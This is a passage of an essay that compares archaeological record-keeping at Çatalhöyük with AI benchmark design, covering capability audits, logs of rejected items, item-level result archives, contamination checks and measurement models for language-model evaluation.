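Kalaitzidis proposes an audit to break the circle. The auditor first states the capability claimed for a system and identifies which theory of that capability the claim relies on. The auditor then derives what the system and its surroundings would have to be like if the theory were true. Finally, the auditor checks whether the proposed test could distinguish a system with the right mechanism from one that gets the same results another way.

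He tries it on a 2026 proposal by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik for machines that learn without people managing their training. Their design has one part that learns by observation, another that learns by acting and a third that switches between them. They suggest testing it by measuring how many attempts it needs to learn a new task, compared with a person, and how many hours of language it must hear to reach a child's level.

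The proposal draws on cybernetics, a field founded by the mathematician Norbert Wiener. As Kalaitzidis presents Wiener's account, learning requires a live feedback loop in which the system acts, its surroundings respond, and the response corrects what the system does next. Counting attempts can't show whether there is such a loop, because a system with enough earlier training might master a new task in very few attempts without one. Kalaitzidis would interfere with the feedback and see whether learning suffers. If it doesn't, the system wasn't relying on the loop.

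That is a good suggestion. It resembles the trick that exposed Pettersson's assistants, who kept reporting flashes when no particle could reach the screen. The experiment could have either result, and people who disagree about what learning is could still agree on whether the system got worse. It would count as evidence by Kosso and Wylie's standard.

The audit as a whole is less convincing. Kalaitzidis carries out only this one, on paper, and says that the procedure yields candidate criteria that still need empirical testing. He expects independent auditors to reach similar requirements. But if they don't, he counts their disagreement as "a finding rather than a defect", so it is hard to see what disagreement would count against the method. His view is reasonable when auditors start from different theories, but much less so when they derive different requirements from the same theory.

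The auditor also has to decide how much of a theory the claim relies on. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik could reply that they took some ideas from Wiener without adopting his whole account of learning. Kalaitzidis insists that a simplified version must keep what the original tradition considered essential. Yet he concedes that some of the traditions they cite deny that competence can be separated from its setting and transferred to another. No test of a general ability to learn could satisfy someone who believed that, so Kalaitzidis's requirement can't help anyone choose between two such tests.

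He also requires a benchmark to identify the mechanism, so a benchmark fails if a system without the right mechanism can pass it, or if it can't single out a system that has the right one. But people often do the same thing in different ways. One person works out Mira's wait by listing the boats until she passes nine o'clock. Another notes that 110 minutes have passed since the first boat. Two full 40-minute gaps account for 80 of those minutes, and the remaining 30 leave ten minutes until the next boat. Both people can read a timetable, and a test that accepted only one method would be a worse test of that ability.

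The mechanism matters when it affects how a model answers other questions. Suppose one model calculates the wait and another has memorised common timetables, and both answer the original question correctly. If the boats start running every 37 minutes, they leave at 7:10, 7:47, 8:24 and 9:01, and Mira waits one minute. The first model should get this right and the second probably won't. The team can test this by changing the question, without looking inside either model.

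Kalaitzidis comes close to accepting this, since he would judge his own method by how well it predicts behaviour in new conditions. By that standard, knowing the mechanism is useful because it improves predictions of performance. A scientist who wants to understand how models reason has another reason to care about the mechanism, but the ferry company doesn't need to share it.

Developers can train on 37-minute timetables too. If they then train on every kind of interval and the model handles new ones correctly, it has learned to read timetables, and it hardly matters that a benchmark prompted the training. Training for a test does the most harm when the test covers only a small part of what people want it to measure. Kalaitzidis suggests using open-ended video games, where evaluators can change the rules and surroundings, but warns that the games would become another proxy if their tasks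 and scores became a fixed target.

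## Do Hodder's remedies work, and do they suit benchmarks?

Hodder didn't think archaeologists could stop interpreting what they dig, so he looked for ways to let other people see and challenge their interpretations. By 2000 he had listed twelve, including virtual reconstructions and anthropologists who studied the archaeologists. Four directly concern the excavation record. Excavators kept diaries alongside their context sheets. Laboratory specialists toured the trenches and agreed with the excavators on what to analyse first. The project put its database online, and teams from different countries dug different parts of the site.

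*Revisiting reflexive archaeology at Çatalhöyük* (Berggren, Dell'Unto and colleagues, 2015) describes how these remedies had fared after about twenty years. Ten members of the project, including Hodder, wrote the article, so they had an interest in success, but they still report several failures.

### The diaries

At first only the excavators had to keep a diary, and they did so unevenly. The project later asked everyone, including laboratory staff, for two entries a week, and in 2012 it began posting an excerpt each day in the dig house. The team on the site's East Mound wrote 7 entries in 2011 and nearly 150 in 2012 and 2013, though the article doesn't make clear whether the second figure is yearly or a total. The team had less digging to write about in 2011, which was a study season, but Berggren and colleagues think this explains only part of the rise. They are probably right, though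 nobody can tell how much of the rest was due to the posted excerpts.

Having more entries doesn't necessarily make them more useful. Sandoval García compared the 47 diary entries he could find for Building 49 at Çatalhöyük with 532 context sheets from the London dig, about 30 percent of its total, and 501 from a medieval monastery in Scotland. Building 49 was one of the few buildings at Çatalhöyük whose excavators had kept a diary systematically. He then sorted the excavators' doubts and changes of mind into three groups.

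| Records | Affected an interpretation | Persisted but made no difference | Settled by further digging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Çatalhöyük diaries | 42.8% | 12.5% | 44.8% |
| London sheets | 48.1% | 9.4% | 42.5% |
| Scottish sheets | 71.2% | 14.0% | 14.8% |

Almost a fifth of the information in the diaries concerned doubts and changes of mind, a larger share than on either set of sheets. But further digging settled nearly half of those doubts, and Sandoval García considers that half trivial. One digger wrote that a bull's horn might be attached to a wall, and a later entry reported that it wasn't. Anyone interested in the wall needs only the final answer. (The London figure is less wasteful than it looks, because most of the settled doubts there are corrections to diagrams and drawings.)

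The sheets had a different fault. Excavators often noted a serious doubt on them without discussing the evidence. By Sandoval García's measure, such poorly explained doubts came to 21.9 percent in the London sheets and 23.5 percent in the Scottish ones, compared with 8.6 percent in the diaries.

Hodder's standard for what is trivial is open to question. A wrong first guess is useless to someone who wants to know about the horn, but a team that samples pits and hearths at different rates needs its first guesses to correct its totals. The three sites also differed in preservation, not just recording methods. Building 49 was very well preserved, so its excavators had fewer real puzzles to write about.

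Comparing the diaries with the forms that the same excavators filled in would be more telling. Allison Mickel has done this, and argues that only the diaries preserve the steps by which excavators reached their conclusions. Sandoval García found at least one exception. The excavators of Building 49 had recorded a hole left by the removal of a post. One of them later noticed plaster inside it and no scar on the wall behind, and argued in the diary that it was a tall, thin bin. Much the same argument appears on the context sheet. Sandoval García checked only a few sheets, so this example shows that the sheet had room for such reasoning, but not that excavators usually put it there.

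The diaries failed more seriously on the question of what the building was. Mellaart had thought that some buildings at Çatalhöyük were houses and others were shrines, but the new project had come to regard them as houses. The diaries were supposed to bring out assumptions like this one. Yet in 47 entries over three seasons, none of the diggers discussed whether Building 49 was a house, because they wrote only about what puzzled them.

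### Tours, searches and separate teams

The tours worked better. One digger found what looked like blue paint on some plaster, and a specialist who visited the trench that afternoon suggested that the colour might be smoke damage. The most common kind of useful doubt in the diaries was a change of mind prompted by the laboratory, and Sandoval García counts the exchange between diggers and specialists among the method's greatest strengths. The exchange probably worked because the diggers got new information while they could still act on it.

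But the diaries seldom record why people on the tours chose one sample over another, although they were meant to. The tours also exposed a division between the laboratory staff, who were mostly academics with their own research questions, and the excavators, who came mainly from commercial archaeology and were, as Berggren and colleagues put it, "the paid labour of the project". The project has since tried to involve excavators in the research.

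The database proved less flexible than its designers had hoped, and by 2015 the project was trying to replace it. It could also be hard to search. When Sandoval García searched for diary entries by building, he found 17. Searching by the rooms inside the building produced 27 more, and searching by author another three. Someone who searched only by building would have missed almost two-thirds of the entries without knowing it. Apart from the project's own publications and his thesis, he knew of no research that had used the diaries.

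The separate teams did produce different views of the site, but Berggren and colleagues say that having separate teams also fragmented the project. The project later mixed the teams, which made their work more alike and helped them understand one another.

### A log of rejected questions

In benchmark design, the closest equivalent to a diary would be a log of the items a team rejects. The ferry team wrote 300 questions and kept 200. Suppose it logged dropping 40 because all three trial models answered them correctly, 35 because they were faulty and 25 because they didn't fit the rest. A reader interested in everyday competence could put back only the 40 easy questions. If the model that scored 150 out of 200 also answers all 40 correctly, its score rises from 75 percent to 79 percent (190 out of 240).

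To do this, readers need the questions and the model's answers as well as the reasons. Teams often publish only the questions they keep. If nobody saves the rest, readers can't tell whether the team removed 40 easy questions or 40 questions about stranded passengers.

The record at Çatalhöyük suggests keeping the log short. An account of every conversation about the ferry question would be tedious, and hardly anyone would read it. The log needs only the original wording, the reason for the decision and any disagreement that remained. Since people neglect diaries that seem to serve no purpose, the team could set its software to require a reason before anyone can delete a question.

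The team could also adapt the tours by asking someone from the ferry company's help desk to read the trial answers before it settles on the final questions. She might point out that passengers would be happy with "She takes the 9:10 boat", or that no question covers a cancelled sailing. The team could fix the first problem later by marking the answers again, but the second requires a new question, which is much easier to add before the team has tested 30 models.

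Neither remedy would reliably reveal an assumption that everyone shares. If the whole team assumes that timetable sums test practical reasoning, nobody will reject a question for being a timetable sum, and the log will have no entry about it.

### Digging once and marking again

The main practical difference between excavation records and benchmark records favours benchmarks, because a team can mark saved answers as often as it likes, but an excavator can't put a floor back after digging through it.

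Archaeologists have narrowed the difference a little. In 2012, specialists in human remains at Çatalhöyük began making 3D models of burials from photographs. One grave held a circular heap of limb bones and skulls above a headless man. At the time, the excavators couldn't tell whether someone had removed his head before the burial or reopened the grave to get it. The models showed that the heap lay in a small cut directly above where a head would have been. Berggren and colleagues concluded that people had dug down to take the skull, put other people's bones in the hole and closed it again.

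So a good enough record can let people answer a question that nobody could answer in the trench. But the models show only the surfaces that the excavators chose to uncover. As Sandoval García points out, people still have to decide where one layer ends and the next begins before a camera can record the boundary.

Saved answers have similar limits, since some scoring rules need more than the letter a model chose. Companies also withdraw old models. After that, anyone can re-mark the saved answers, but unsaved answers are lost, like the excavated floor, and nobody can ask the model a reworded question or try it on the items the team rejected.

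*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* proposes that evaluators publish individual results along with the total whenever law and ethics allow. To show that this is feasible, the researchers built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. Each record stores the original question separately from the exact input the model received, along with the model's settings, its response and the score. Evaluators already have the responses, so they only need to convert, check and upload them, though somebody has to pay to maintain the archive.

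With these data, outsiders can calculate how hard each item is from the share of the available marks that models earn on it. They can also calculate how well it separates strong models from weak ones by comparing each model's score on the item with its total on the other items. The archive's builders did this for 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Experts had reviewed the questions, but many were very easy for recent models, and some hardly separated strong models from weak ones.

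bAbI Task 15 tests simple deduction. A typical question states that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of. The researchers grouped about 1,000 of these questions by the pattern of models' scores on them, and the groups matched the answers. All 240 questions with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell into another. The third group contained nearly all the "mouse" and "cat" questions.

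If the scores reflected only deduction, it shouldn't matter which animal was the answer. The researchers suggest that some models may favour certain animals, perhaps choosing wolves because people commonly fear them. A reader who had only each model's average could not have discovered this.

But OpenEval's item records have no place for a team's reason for keeping an item, or for the items the team rejected. Someone could use the archive to calculate the difficulty of the ferry team's 200 questions without learning that there had once been 300. Adding one field for an item's status and another for the reason would be a small change, and it would combine the diary with the database.

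Publishing the questions also makes contamination more likely, since developers may train on them by accident or on purpose. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* answers that developers can more easily filter out test questions if they have a list of them. It also suggests delaying publication, restricting some data to registered researchers, or holding some items back.

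Suppose the ferry team publishes 150 questions, chosen at random, and keeps 50 secret. A later model gets 90 percent of the published questions right and 70 percent of the secret ones. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large, so the team would have good reason to suspect contamination. With only 50 secret questions, a gap of five points would be weak evidence of it.

Keeping the 50 questions secret also prevents outsiders from checking them for wrong answers or unfair marking. After the audits of SWE-bench, it would be unwise to assume that there are no such faults. Letting a few independent reviewers see the secret questions seems a reasonable compromise, though according to the paper, nobody has yet established how well such safeguards work in practice.

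### Writing the theory down first

A team can also state its assumptions before it tests anything. Jo and Wilson want evaluators to begin with an explicit theory of capability and derive their calculations from it. They don't claim to know which theory is right. Their proposal is less demanding than the audit in *The Evaluation Trap*, because it doesn't require a benchmark to identify the mechanism behind a model's answers.

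They start with classical test theory, which treats a score as a true value plus random error. Evaluators who report a plain average usually rely on this theory without mentioning it. But language models can also respond in systematic ways to small changes in wording, so Jo and Wilson add a term for that:

$$\phi_i = \theta_i + s(x_i) + \epsilon_i$$

Here φ is the model's observed score on question *i*, θ is its capability on that question, *s* is the effect of the wording *x*, and ε is random error. Suppose a model correctly answers one wording of the ferry question in 90 percent of attempts, a second in 75 percent and a third in 60 percent. The average is 75 percent, so the first wording adds 15 points and the third takes 15 away. A team that wrote only the first version would report 90 percent and could not separate the model's capability from the effect of the wording.

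Using several wordings helps only if they are a fair sample of the ways people would naturally ask the question. Jo and Wilson acknowledge that nobody can know the full range of natural wordings, and that the choice of variations remains an assumption. Their method still relies on theory, but a critic can now see that theory and propose another wording.

Another of their theories describes a model as having or lacking particular skills. The model usually answers a question correctly if it has the required skills and incorrectly if it doesn't, apart from occasional slips and lucky guesses. The evaluator has to decide whether a question requires all of its listed skills or any one of them.

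The ferry question illustrates both. A model must understand the timetable and do arithmetic, but it can do the arithmetic either by listing the boats or by dividing the time since the first one. Suppose models slip 10 percent of the time and guess correctly 5 percent of the time. A model that understands the timetable but can only list boats should then succeed 90 percent of the time. An evaluator who mistakenly thinks the question requires both methods would expect that model to succeed only 5 percent of the time, and after seeing a score of 90 percent would wrongly conclude that it can also divide.

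In Jo and Wilson's experiment, the choice of theory even affected how one model's results compared across tasks. A Qwen model had the same average accuracy on a task about word categories and a task about sarcasm. Under the theory that accounts for difficulty, its estimated ability was lower on the sarcasm task because those questions were easier.

The more elaborate theories require more data or judgment. An average requires no extra data. To adjust for difficulty, evaluators need good estimates of each item's properties, usually from the results of many other models. To estimate separate skills, somebody has to decide which skills each question requires, and a mistake there can make the detailed results worse than a plain average. A developer who wants to know quickly whether a change has broken the model may reasonably settle for the average. Jo and Wilson don't object to such quick tests,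 but they want the assumptions stated in case people later use the scores for something else.

For that purpose they offer an Evaluation Card, which asks evaluators four things.

- What should a higher score mean?
- Do the tasks have an underlying structure, such as a set of separate skills?
- Which sources of variation did the evaluators average over, and which did they hold fixed?
- Do the conclusions survive under other plausible theories?

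The card takes little effort and seems worth using even when the more elaborate statistics don't. With it, the ferry team would have had to define "practical reasoning" before arguing about "She takes the 9:10 boat". But the card is a standard form, and Hodder complained that people tend to record only what a form requires. A team could write "higher scores mean better reasoning" in the first box and learn nothing. The last question is the hardest to answer with a stock phrase, because the team has to analyse its results in another way and report what changed.

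### Different teams, the same answers

One reason to involve a second team is that people who share an assumption may not think of the alternative that would expose it. MMLU got something like this check by accident, when one group's marking program gave LLaMA-65B a much lower score than the other two groups' programs did. Until people compared the results, few leaderboard readers would have thought that the way a program finds a model's answer could affect the score so much.

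After EleutherAI changed its program to match the others, the scores became easier to compare, and the disagreement that had revealed the problem disappeared. Mixing teams at Çatalhöyük had a similar effect, and in both cases the gain was probably worth the loss. But a newcomer who saw only the matching programs would have less reason to ask why they marked answers that way.

Recht's team went further and built a second ImageNet test from new photographs. But the team deliberately followed the original procedure, so it couldn't test its assumptions. To test those, two teams would have to start from the same brief description of a capability and write their questions and marking rules independently.

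Benchmark teams could learn more from this than excavators can. At Çatalhöyük the teams dug different parts of the mound, so a difference between their findings might come from their methods or from the buildings. Two benchmark teams can test the same model and then mark each other's answers. Suppose they get these scores.

| | First team's marking | Second team's marking |
|---|---|---|
| First team's questions | 75% | 81% |
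| Second team's questions | 62% | 68% |

If each team had published only its own result, readers would have seen 75 percent and 68 percent, a fairly small disagreement. The full table shows that the second team's marking is six points more generous and its questions are 13 points harder for this model, differences that partly cancel out. The teams could now ask whether the questions that account for the 13 points belong in a test of practical reasoning.

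Two teams cost about twice as much as one, and they may still share assumptions if their members trained in the same places and read the same papers. Variety also makes comparison harder. If every developer wrote its own questions and marked the answers in its own way, nobody could tell whether a higher score came from a better model or an easier test.

Much of this conflict goes away if evaluators standardise what they save and let people use it in different ways. A common format for questions, responses and reasons for rejection wouldn't require anyone to agree about practical reasoning, and it would make disagreements easier to investigate. The format needs revising from time to time, since whoever designs it decides what is worth recording. But excavators have shared context sheets for decades while arguing about what the contexts were.

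When comparing models, evaluators should also choose one set of questions and one marking rule in advance, and report results from the alternatives as checks. Otherwise, a developer who could defend scores of 62, 68, 75 or 81 percent will probably advertise the highest one.
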